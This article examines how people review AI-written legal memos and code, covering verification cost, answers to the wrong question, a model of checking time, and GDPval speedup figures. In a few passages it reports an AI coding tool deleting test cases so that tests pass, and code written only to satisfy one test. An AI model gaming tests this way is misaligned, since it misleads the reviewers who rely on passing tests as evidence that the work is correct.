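# Reviewing AI-generated legal work and code: speed, accuracy and answers to the wrong question

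## What reviewing AI output involves

AI systems write legal memos, contracts, court filings and computer code in minutes. Before anyone files a document, sends it to a client or adds code to a working program, a person has to check whether the work is fit for that use, and that person is usually responsible for it afterwards. Lawyers and programmers reviewed their colleagues' work long before AI, but that work had normally taken hours or days to produce.

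In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who ask the same AI system for the same one-page brief, with figures from three companies' official filings. Writing the brief by hand would take 90 minutes. One analyst checks the AI's version against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes without checking. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes, but that brief still contains two wrong figures, and whoever finds them later will spend time correcting them. Both analysts had to decide how long to spend checking before they knew what they would find.

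The *draft* is the AI system's output before anyone has checked it. The *verification cost* is the time, money and skill needed to establish that the draft is fit to use. An *escaped defect* is an error still in the work when someone files it, sends it or merges it into a program. Lijo defines a defect as anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or an invented citation, and proposes that an independent auditor look for defects without knowing whether AI helped with the work.

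Some tasks are much harder to verify than others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that verification is harder when feedback is slow or the necessary expertise is scarce. Both are often true of contracts. A badly drafted clause may cause no trouble until a dispute years later, and few people in the company may be able to spot it before then.

### Legal review before AI

Cite-checking is the most methodical way lawyers check one another's work. Boston College's *Resources for Research Assistants*, a law library guide, divides it into substance and style. Checking for substance means confirming that every statement has an appropriate source and that the source supports it. If an author attributes a remark to one of James Madison's letters, the checker finds and reads the letter. Checking for style means checking the citation's format. HeinOnline, a legal database, says the checker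 should also confirm that a cited case is still good law, since a later court may have overruled it.

A senior lawyer also reads what a junior lawyer has written. Professional rules impose a general duty to supervise but do not prescribe a method of review. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers, and Supervisory Lawyers* (2006), for instance, requires a lawyer who directly supervises another to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows the rules of conduct.

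Finally, someone signs the work, and in civil cases in the US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure attaches consequences to that signature. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, explains that a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal contentions. The lawyer also certifies that the factual contentions have evidence behind them, or are likely to have it after further investigation if the paper identifies them as such. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the signer cannot leave this judgment to "some trusted subordinate", and that courts could sanction only the signer, not the law firm. The current text of the rule, which Counsel Stack reproduces, keeps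 the signer's duty but now makes the firm jointly responsible except in exceptional circumstances.

Richmond observes that lawyers often sign by rote under this system, without considering what the signature certifies. Any comparison between AI-assisted and unaided legal work therefore needs to count the errors missed in the unaided work too.

### Code review before AI

Programmers on a shared project usually submit code changes for review in a *pull request* before merging them into the project. Automated tests run the changed program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A second programmer then reads the changed lines, asks questions, requests corrections, and approves or rejects the pull request.

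Besides catching errors, code review helps a team share knowledge of its own system, according to *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026). If the person who submitted a change cannot explain why it works, the engineer who has to repair it in the middle of the night probably can't either.

Code reviewers also had an incomplete view of the software before AI systems began to submit changes, and their time was already scarce. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes large organisations whose software spans many repositories, with tests that are incomplete or too slow to run in full on every change. Reviewers there see only a small part of the system.

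### What the older routines assumed

Reviewers in both professions relied on the author to have understood the task and read the sources. A junior lawyer who cites a decision has normally opened it, and has probably also read the client's letter and knows where the client does business. A programmer who fixes a fault has normally had to find it first. A senior colleague could therefore examine the difficult passages, sample the rest and ask the author about anything odd. Reviewers could also learn something from good presentation, because a careful, well-organised memo took effort to write.

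A reviewer can take none of this for granted with an AI draft. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that AI generates plausible scientific papers, but readers who want reliability have to check for it. Asking the author may not help. Stein (2025) quotes a contributor who submitted a large change to OCaml, a programming language, without writing any of it, and who had no more insight into the code than its reviewers did. The contributor wrote about one decision in the code: "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it."

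The best-known consequence is the *hallucination*, false or invented material that an AI system presents as fact, such as a court decision that does not exist. Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, argues that hallucinations occur because the model has no grasp of whether a fact is accurate, and concludes that lawyers must verify everything a model produces. In the academic article behind that commentary, *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj argues that this duty will often make the net value of AI negligible. This argument rests on lawyers' professional duties, and measurements of checking time could support or contradict it.

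### Statement checks and question checks

Verifying everything in a draft can mean two different jobs. In a *statement check*, the reviewer compares each claim, citation or line with its source or with a test. Cite-checking for substance is the standard legal form, and running a program's tests is the nearest equivalent for code. In a *question check*, the reviewer considers whether the draft as a whole answers what the client or manager asked, for the right facts, jurisdiction or version. A statement check catches a hallucinated case as soon as someone tries to find it, but may miss a *wrong-question answer*, which can be accurate and still address a different question or problem from the one set.

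Suppose a company in Florida asks its lawyer whether it can hold a departing salesperson to a one-year promise not to work for a competitor. The AI draft applies California law, under which such promises are void with narrow exceptions, and correctly quotes the statute and three decisions. Florida courts enforce many such agreements, so the company may give up a claim it could have won. A cite-checker will find that the authorities exist, support the text and remain good law. An attentive checker would probably notice that every citation is Californian, but the cite-check does not require anyone to ask why. Subtler versions of the error, such as a correct account of a statute as it stood before an amendment, are harder to notice.

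The same thing happens with code. An online shop displays an error message whenever a customer enters an expired discount code, because the program looks for a discount that no longer exists and then fails to save the order. The shop's manager asks an AI system for a repair, and it makes a small change to the code that intercepts the error and lets the program continue. The message disappears, the existing tests pass and each new line works as written, but the shop still loses the order and now nobody receives a warning. To discover this, the reviewer has to ask what caused the message.

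Tests give less protection than one might expect, because a pass shows only that the code agrees with the existing tests. In *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, a discussion among LLVM compiler developers, one contributor reports that an AI tool, trying to get the tests to pass, kept deleting test cases the contributor had added. This single remark cannot show how common the behaviour is. Jarmak describes a less obvious version: the tests pass and the reviewer sees a compact set of changes, but the record does not establish whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour.

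A *specification*, a written statement of what the code or document must do, made independently of the draft, helps with this. For the online shop, one line requiring the program to save an order with an expired code at full price would have been enough. The patch fails that requirement. Independence matters because an AI system that has misunderstood the task can repeat the mistake in the tests it writes for its own code.

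However, a specification can itself be wrong, as formal verification in mathematics illustrates. A computer checks a proof against a statement written in a precise formal language, which is about as strict as such a check can be. But Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that people must still determine whether the formal statement represents the problem mathematicians meant to solve.

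In security and compliance work, an AI draft can describe the wrong control. A *control* is a specific safeguard that a standard or policy requires and an auditor can test, such as removing an employee's access to company systems when the employee leaves. If a customer asks how a company does this and the draft accurately describes the company's quarterly review of all user accounts, that is a *wrong-control answer*, because the review does not establish how quickly the company removes a former employee's access.

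Some errors do not belong clearly to either kind of check. *VeriHarness* (2026), a study of AI systems that verify other AI systems' work, examined claims for which every attempt at a task gave the same wrong value and an AI challenger still upheld it. In one group of these errors, the value was for the right quantity but used the wrong definition, period or version of the source. A reviewer who looks up such a figure will find it in a genuine document, under what seems to be the right heading, and can tell that it is wrong only by checking it against the exact wording of the request.

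The two checks also differ in what determines how long they take. A statement check takes longer when there are more statements. A question check may take a few seconds if the reviewer only has to look at the client's address, or most of a day if the reviewer has to reconstruct the cause of a software fault.

### Why the length of a draft matters

Before AI, a long memo took longer to write than a short one, which put some limit on how much a colleague had to read. AI removes that limit because the same two-line instruction can return three pages or thirty. If a reviewer needs five minutes to find and read each cited authority, cite-checking takes 50 minutes for a memo with ten citations and 200 minutes for one with forty.

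A contributor makes a similar comparison for code in *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a forum discussion. Writing a small feature by hand, with tests, would have taken about an hour, while asking an AI system for it and reading the result would have taken about five minutes. The maintainer, who decides what enters the project, would have to review the submission either way. The contributor's effort therefore falls by more than 90%, while the maintainer's stays the same, at least until contributors submit more.

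In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), a maintainer of Perl software describes reviewing and merging that many AI-written changes alone, or about 27 a day with no days off. The maintainer barred the AI system from merging its own work, and reports rejecting wrong approaches and demanding explanations. Because the maintainer is the one judging the quality of the review, the account shows that one person can handle this volume but not how many defects the review missed.

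Evidence from before AI gives some reason to worry that reviews get worse when reviewers have less time per item. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are on average less likely to be valid. However, *Queue & AI* (2026) notes that every additional minute of review delays the tasks waiting behind it.

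Length is a rough guide to how much effort it takes to check AI output. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI-driven discovery, allows for checking effort to grow faster than length, but this is a modelling assumption, not a finding. Celik and Al-Hashimi caution against inferring checking time from length, because a brief answer may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. They add that a claim an expert can judge in minutes may take a novice days. The safer conclusion is that more statements mean more checking for a given reviewer and kind of material.

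### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Models of checking use assumptions about error rates and costs to make predictions, which still need to be tested. Tests of AI systems count how often drafts go wrong on a fixed set of tasks, usually with no human reviewer involved. Randomized experiments with people can measure average time and errors with and without AI. But Lijo shows that if participants do each task only once, such an experiment cannot recover the time saved on any particular task and can only set limits on the share of tasks that AI made faster. Company records cover a large amount of real work but often lack a comparable group that worked without AI, and surveys record what people believe about their own checking. A court case or a rejected pull request shows that a particular failure happened, but not how often similar failures occur.

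## Models of when checking pays

Yuvaraj defines the net value of AI to a lawyer as the efficiency gain minus the verification cost. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, a commentary on Yuvaraj's article, quotes the definitions. The efficiency gain includes savings in time, salaries and the firm's other resources. The verification cost includes checking for completeness and relevance, so it covers checking whether the output answers the right question as well as whether its statements are accurate.

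Almost anyone could accept that AI's net value is its efficiency gain minus the cost of verification, but the size of that cost is disputed. Yuvaraj hypothesizes that any increase in efficiency will bring a correspondingly greater cost of verification, because the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important checking becomes. Yuvaraj therefore claims that AI's net value in research, drafting and document review will often be negligible. Yuvaraj adds that lawyers have to check the result itself because they can't see how an AI system got from the question to the answer.

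*Caveat Lector* (2024) had made a similar argument earlier, that putting a lot of effort into verifying every response largely defeats the purpose of using the tool. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) limits the problem to core legal work, because low-stakes tasks take little effort to verify.

The commentary in Above the Law gives an example in which an AI system does research that would have taken a lawyer 10 hours and returns an answer with 25 citations. The lawyer must confirm that each case exists and supports the stated point, which could take eight hours or more by the commentary's estimate. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per case. If each case took five minutes, the check would take a little over two hours and the lawyer would still save most of the 10 hours. The commentary gives no measurements to support either the 10-hour or the eight-hour figure, and its conclusion depends almost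 entirely on how long each case takes to check.

### What divides Yuvaraj from the critics

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, replies that verification is already part of a lawyer's job. Lawyers check junior colleagues' memos, summaries of evidence, expert reports and briefs that partners wrote. The critique argues that a first draft of perhaps 60% quality saves meaningful time because the lawyer can start editing at once. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways, and that people misstate judgments too. It gives no timings for the 60% draft, though it refers to a study of firms that use these tools.

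Yuvaraj and Slaw differ on whether checking an AI draft is additional work. Suppose a memo takes six hours to write by hand and one hour to check, while an AI version takes half an hour to produce and two hours to check. Yuvaraj subtracts both hours of checking from the time AI saves on writing, which leaves a net saving of three and a half hours. Slaw subtracts only the extra hour, because someone would have spent the other hour checking anyway, so the saving is four and a half hours.

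How much of this checking is extra work depends on what lawyers did before AI. With an AI draft, the reading a lawyer would normally do during research comes afterwards and counts as verification. But according to the critique on Slaw, many litigators never did this reading and relied on headnotes, the short summaries printed above a judgment, or on citations copied from old briefs. If so, AI has exposed a check that lawyers were already skipping. In the comments, a reader with more than thirty years in practice disputes this and adds that invented cases create extra work, because a lawyer may search for a long time before concluding that a case doesn't exist.

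Yuvaraj says lawyers must always check everything, but *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI, permits less verification when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. A lawyer who cannot run such a test has to verify everything or accept a significant risk. To decide how much checking is enough, a lawyer needs to know the tool's error rate and roughly how much harm an error would cause.

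### Lijo's model of checking time

In *Counting the Bandages*, an October 2026 preprint, independent researcher Lijo builds a model from these two quantities. Lijo prepared the preprint with substantial help from Anthropic's AI system Claude. The mathematics comes from search theory, which a US Navy research group developed in the 1940s to decide how long to look for something that may not be there.

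Lijo first defines three quantities that anyone can measure without accepting the model:

- *Time saved* is the share of the unaided working time that people no longer spend when they use AI, including the time they spend checking.
- *Excess escaped defects* is the share of finished work with a defect when people use AI, minus the share when they do not. It is negative if AI helps people catch their own mistakes.
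- The *break-even defect cost* is the average number of minutes saved per task divided by the excess escaped defects.

If AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, the break-even point is 18 divided by 0.03, or 600 minutes per defect. The tool is worth using only if an escaped defect takes less time than that to deal with later. A law firm can compare that figure with its own experience of how long errors take to deal with, so Lijo does not have to assume a value.

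The model itself concerns one reviewer with one draft. It uses these symbols:

- *q* is the probability that the draft contains a defect.
- *V* is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking.
- *k* is the average number of minutes needed to find a defect that is there.
- *R* is the number of minutes needed to repair a defect the reviewer has found.
- *c* is the number of minutes an escaped defect costs later, whoever spends them. It is larger than *R*.

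The chance of finding a defect within *V* minutes, if there is one, is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/k).

Lijo calls this the detection curve. Each extra minute of checking turns up fewer defects than the one before. If *k* is 5 minutes, a 5-minute check finds 63% of defects, a 10-minute check 86% and a 15-minute check 95%.

The reviewer wants to keep the total expected time as low as possible, counting the check, the repairs and the later cost of whatever escapes:

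V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c].

The first minute of checking finds a defect with a probability of roughly *q/k*, and each defect found saves *c − R* minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if *q* is greater than *k/(c − R)*. It then remains worthwhile until the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered defect falls to this threshold, which takes *k* × ln(*q* ÷ threshold) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm.

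In Lijo's example, *k* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *c* is 600 minutes, so an escaped defect takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is 5 divided by 590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the formulas to four error rates.

| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Share of defects found | Drafts that still have a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
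| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

When 10% of drafts are wrong, skipping the check would add an average of 60 minutes per draft, all of it later. With the 12-minute check, the expected total is about 18 minutes. When 1% are wrong, the totals are 6.0 minutes without a check and 5.9 minutes with one, so checking makes little difference to the expected time.

### Why a better AI system may not mean fewer errors

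The last column of the table stays at 0.85% until the AI system is good enough to use unchecked. A reviewer who gets better drafts has less reason to keep looking and stops sooner, so about as many defects escape as before. Each tenfold fall in the error rate cuts checking time by 11.5 minutes, as long as the rate stays above the threshold.

This makes some of the argument about out-of-date error rates less important than it looks. Yuvaraj cites a finding that AI tools built for law firms hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, and one objection in the critique on Slaw is that such studies are old. With Lijo's example figures, a reviewer should spend about 15 minutes checking at the lower rate and about 18 at the higher one.

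In the model, higher stakes call for more checking, as Yuvaraj argues, but the increase is modest. If an escaped defect led to a loss of 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the best check at a 10% error rate would take about 24 minutes instead of 12, which could not cancel a saving of several hours. However, Lijo's reviewer can stop while some risk remains. If professional duty requires a lawyer to open every cited case, the checking time depends on the number of cases, and a more accurate AI system does not shorten it.

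Easier checking can lower the number of escaped defects even when a more accurate AI system would not. Suppose links to the exact passages halve *k* to 2.5 minutes. The threshold also halves, to about 0.42%. For drafts that are wrong 10% of the time, the best check falls from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes, and the reviewer misses half as many defects. For drafts that are wrong only 1% of the time, the best check gets longer, from 0.8 to about 2.1 minutes, because extra minutes of checking now catch more defects.

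### Why over-trust looks fast

*Over-trust* means believing that an AI system makes fewer errors than it does, and therefore checking less than the stakes warrant. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a defect but the reviewer believes only 1% do. The reviewer checks for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes and misses 85% of the defects, so about 8.5% of the finished drafts still contain a defect.

A reviewer who trusts the AI too much and underestimates its error rate would spend about 12 minutes less on each draft, because they would do less checking and repairing. Once the later effects of the extra defects are counted, however, the reviewer would lose 33.5 minutes per draft. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten would waste much less time, about 7 minutes per draft. Lijo has tested the prediction about over-trust only on an AI reviewer, not on people.

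### How many clean audits justify skipping the check

A reviewer can stop checking if the error rate is below the threshold, but someone first has to estimate that rate by auditing drafts thoroughly. If the true rate were 0.85%, an auditor would find no defects in 352 drafts only about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds none in 352 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean drafts needed for 95% confidence is 3 divided by the threshold.

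The auditor needs more clean drafts when a defect would do more harm. If an undetected defect leads to 6,000 minutes of lost time, the error-rate threshold falls to about 0.08% and the auditor needs almost 3,600 clean drafts. The test is also hard to pass. An AI system with a true error rate of 0.5%, which is good enough to use unchecked in Lijo's original example, has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row.

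A successful run of audits applies only to the kind of task audited. *From Process to Evidence* points out that an AI system's performance can change while its version name stays the same, so the result may not last. A firm that handles a few dozen similar contracts a year may never collect enough audits to skip review on this basis.

### What the model assumes

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters, that repairs introduce no new errors, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check, reads the whole draft and never mistakes correct work for a defect. Real drafts can have several errors, and a repair to one clause can break another.

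The constant escape rate depends on the shape of the detection curve. Lijo tried other curves, in which the chance of finding a defect rises or falls as the check goes on. With these curves, the logarithmic formula for checking time failed and the escape rate changed as the AI system improved. The result for over-trust held up better. In all 12 comparisons, the over-trusting reviewer was at least as fast and let through at least as many defects, and in 11 of them was strictly faster and let through strictly more.

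If the reviewer stops at the first defect instead of reading the whole draft, the rate of errors that get past review is 0.60% when 30% of drafts are defective and 0.84% when 2% are. The AI system with fewer defective drafts therefore leaves slightly more errors in the finished work.

The detection curve also never reaches 100%. That assumption fits an open-ended search for a missing argument better than a check of ten citations, because a reviewer can check every item on a list. In Lijo's own experiment, an AI reviewer that looked up every line missed no errors.

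The most doubtful assumption for an organisation may be that the reviewer counts all the time that a missed error takes up later. Often the client or another team loses that time. If a reviewer cares about only 60 of the 600 minutes, their threshold for checking becomes 5 divided by 50, or 10%, and drafts that are wrong 10% of the time go out unchecked. Correcting over-trust would not help, because this reviewer already knows the error rate.

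### Errors that more of the same check cannot find

The detection curve assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the defect, which is true only if the check can reveal it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of AI citation checking, warns that tools which confirm only that a case exists will miss citations to real cases that do not support the claim. Spending another ten minutes confirming that the case exists would not reveal that problem.

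An extension of Lijo's example can include answers to the wrong question. The extension is not Lijo's, and its rates are assumed for illustration. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain a false statement, as before, and a separate 2% answer the wrong question. Statement checks never reveal the second kind of error, so after the 12-minute check, 0.85% of drafts go out with a false statement and the full 2% go out answering the wrong question. At 600 minutes each, the wrong-question answers add an average loss of 12 minutes per draft, however long the statement check lasts.

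Suppose the reviewer has two more minutes. Spending them on the statement check would save an expected 1.7 minutes or so later, which is less than the check takes. If the reviewer instead rereads the client's request and compares it with the draft, and this catches 80% of wrong-question answers, the expected saving is 0.02 × 0.8 × 590, or about 9.4 minutes. Subtracting the two minutes spent leaves a net saving of about 7.4 minutes.

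With these figures, spending two minutes checking whether a draft answers the right question saves time on average if more than about 0.4% of drafts answer the wrong one. The estimate of 10 minutes for repairs is probably too low, since a draft that answers the wrong question may need rewriting. If repairs take 100 minutes, the expected saving is still 8 minutes.

The clean-audit rule has the same problem. An auditor who checks only whether statements are true could pass 352 drafts in a row even if seven of them answered the wrong question. The audit would support a claim about false statements but not about how often drafts answer the wrong question.

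### How review time limits the speedup

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used measured times in a similar calculation in *GDPval*. GDPval is a set of work tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI uses to test AI systems. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the AI output with a human expert's version without being told which was which.

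For 220 of these tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to assess an AI version. The calculation supposes that the expert asks the AI system for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H.

*M* is the AI system's working time, *R* is the review time (in Lijo's formulas, *R* is repair time), *H* is the expert's time to do the task, and *w* is the *win rate*, how often graders preferred the AI version to the human one. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes and *w* was 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speedup rises to 1.39 times.

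OpenAI's announcement gave a very different number, saying that the leading AI systems could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark*). It added that this counted only the AI system's running time and billing, not human oversight or the work of fitting the output into a real workplace. The paper gives the corresponding figures for four OpenAI systems.

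| AI system | Win rate | Speedup with no review | Speedup with one try | Speedup with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-4o produced its drafts fastest but left the expert slower than working alone, because so many drafts failed that the expert usually spent 109 minutes on review and then did the task anyway. If the expert tries an AI system only once per task, the system has to win about 28% of the comparisons before the expert saves any time, because generating and reviewing a draft takes roughly that share of the 404 minutes the expert needs to do the task alone.

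Several parts of the calculation probably make AI look slower than it would be in practice. It treats every draft that lost the comparison as useless. When graders looked again at GPT-5's losing drafts, they most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version, and rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. An expert could also repair a weak draft instead of starting again, and would probably get faster at reviewing. Other parts may make AI look better than it is. The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every unsatisfactory draft, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. The experts reported their own working times, and the review times come from grading sessions, so neither is a direct measurement of ordinary office work.

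Lijo calculates how much the assumption about repairs matters. If failed drafts took no time to fix, GPT-5's speedup would be 404 divided by 113.5, or 3.56. The true figure for this workflow therefore lies between 1.12 and 3.56. A better AI system can raise it towards 3.56. With a win rate of 80% and the same times, the speedup would be about 2.1. But even a perfect system that answered instantly could not exceed 3.7 while the expert spent 109 minutes reviewing each draft.

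The disagreement between Yuvaraj and Slaw also affects these numbers. The GDPval calculation includes time to review the AI's work but not the human expert's, although Patwardhan and colleagues say reviewing the expert's work would be common. If the human version also needed a 109-minute review, GPT-5's speedup with one try would rise from 1.12 to about 1.20, and the ceiling would rise from 3.56 to about 4.5. Slaw's point therefore matters, but its effect is small compared with the gap between any of these speedups and 100. These are averages across many occupations, and the ratio of review time to writing time may be quite different for a contract or a code change.

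### When there are more drafts than review hours

In the models so far, the reviewer could always spend more time. *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on limiting submissions to institutions such as courts and patent offices, starts from the case where review time is limited. The number of submissions multiplied by the review time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. A team with 100 hours a week can spend half an hour on each of 200 drafts. If 260 arrive, the team must either leave 60 unreviewed or cut the average review to about 23 minutes.

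If the workload keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year, a one-time increase in reviewers only delays the point at which they are overloaded. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the workload by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. Reviewers can keep up indefinitely only if review capacity grows at the same percentage rate as the work, or if the work's growth is slowed.

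An institution can protect the quality of each review by keeping reviewers' hours fixed and letting unfinished submissions wait. But if submissions keep arriving faster than reviewers can finish them, the backlog and the wait for a decision grow without limit.

*Flow-by-Flow* does not estimate any of these quantities from real institutions, and it calls its central constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. It applies the argument to settings where anyone can submit work, mistakes are serious, a person or organisation is accountable, and no mechanical test can establish that the work is correct. Court filings fit this description. A company's legal department fits it less well because it can decide how many AI drafts to request. Code also fits it less well because software tests can do part of the review.

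A shortage of review time also changes Lijo's result about better AI systems. Suppose 10% of drafts are defective and the best length for a check is 12 minutes, but a team has only 5 minutes per draft. The team finds 63% of the defects, and 3.7% of all drafts go out with an error. If a new AI system reduces the error rate to 2%, the best length falls to 4.3 minutes, which is within the team's limit, and 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI system can therefore give an overloaded team both faster work and fewer errors, if the team does not use the time saved to accept more drafts.

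## Tests of AI systems: answers to a different question

The extension of Lijo's example assumed that 2% of drafts answer the wrong question. Tests of AI systems could in principle measure this rate, but most record only whether an answer was right, and an answer to the wrong question can fall into almost any category of the marking scheme.

By the time an AI system starts writing, it has in effect decided what the request means, which sources matter, which law or software version applies and what counts as finished. If it gets any of these wrong, the work can answer a different question from the one asked, even when every sentence or line of code is accurate.

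### How a wrong-question answer arises

A short request often leaves out a detail, and the system assumes a common meaning. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, an October 2025 test of legal research tools, included a question about whether California law lets a buyer cancel a sale or claim triple damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". An investment lawyer would read this as a question about selling securities. The AI products either assumed it was about real estate or failed to find the right provisions, and scored between 3% and 80%, while the lawyers in the test scored 100%.

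Requests for code have the same gaps. Suppose a shop's manager asks an AI system to merge duplicate customer records, and it writes code that merges any two records with the same email address. The code works as written, but it also combines the order histories of couples who share an email address. The system would have prevented the mistake by asking the manager one question.

A tool may also answer a different question because its search for sources finds a document on a neighbouring subject. Many legal tools search a database for relevant documents and pass them to the AI model along with the question, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked Lexis+ AI, a tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The tool relied on a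 source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. In another test, a question about a lawsuit over a plane crash mentioned a motion to dismiss. Ask Practical Law AI, from the publisher Thomson Reuters, retrieved documents about such motions in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the question was about negligence. To find the right documents, the tool would first have had to do some of the legal analysis.

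An AI coding system can go wrong in the same way if a program has two invoice exports, one for customers and one for the tax office. A user reports the wrong currency in "the invoice export", meaning the tax version, but the system finds the customer version first and changes that.

Irrelevant material in the request can also mislead a model. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to 60 graduate economics problems. The share of correct answers from 38 AI models fell by 12.3 percentage points. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the conclusion followed from the stated reasoning 85% of the time with the passage and 86% without it. The study did not establish that the models were solving a different problem when they failed, but it suggests that a reviewer cannot rely on muddled reasoning to reveal a wrong answer.

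Sometimes a request contains a mistake and the AI system answers without correcting it. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. No judge of that name has ever served on a US court, but the system named a real case that a different judge had decided. In a software project, a user might report that a website's cache, its store of recently used data, is showing old prices, and ask for the cache to refresh more often. If the prices are old because the supplier sends them a day late, and the AI system makes the change anyway, the website does more work and the prices stay old.

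A document can also give an ordinary term its own definition. A contract might define a "business day" as one on which banks are open in both London and New York. A draft that counts business days in the usual way will get a deadline wrong whenever only one of the cities has a holiday. In a company's database, an "active" customer might be one who has paid in the last 30 days, while an AI-written report counts everyone who has logged in. Abbreviations cause similar trouble. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem", when the research paper meant "Blade Vortex Interaction", and then built a consistent explanation on the wrong term.

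The Florida company received an accurate account of the law in the wrong state, California. Lexis+ AI gave an outdated answer when it described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions. That test comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Lexis+ AI cited a later case that had described *Casey* and that no court had overturned, so a cite-checker who confirmed only that the cited case was still good law would have found nothing wrong.

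Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another Thomson Reuters tool, sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the text and left out cases that Westlaw's database flags as bad law. If so, lawyers didn't see the citations that would have warned them the cases were overruled.

In code, the equivalent error is writing for the wrong software version. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 in Python 2, an old version of the programming language, and 3.5 in Python 3, so code written for Python 3 may run on an old system without an error message and still produce wrong totals.

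Finally, the system may achieve an easier goal than the one it was given. For example, a client asks whether it can end a supply contract this month, and the system summarises the termination clause correctly but doesn't assess whether the supplier's late deliveries are serious enough to trigger it. A coding system can make the same mistake by aiming only to pass the tests. The tool in the LLVM discussion deleted test cases, but a system can also do this without changing the tests. If a test expects one particular parcel to cost £12 to ship, code that returns £12 for that parcel passes, even if the price of every other parcel is wrong.

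### How Magesh and colleagues classified answers

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. They tested the three tools on these questions between March and May 2024, so the results describe the products as they were more than two years ago.

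People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. An additional grader, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 of them and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time. The study sorted the answers into three classes:

- *Accurate* answers were correct and cited authority that supported them.
- *Hallucinated* answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim or did not apply.
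- *Incomplete* answers failed to address the question or gave no citation for their main claims. The first group included both refusals and "accurate but unresponsive information".

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 1 in 6 | 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | about 1 in 3 | 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | about 1 in 6 | 62% |

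All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without a legal database. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The extra length gave its answers more chances to include at least one false statement.

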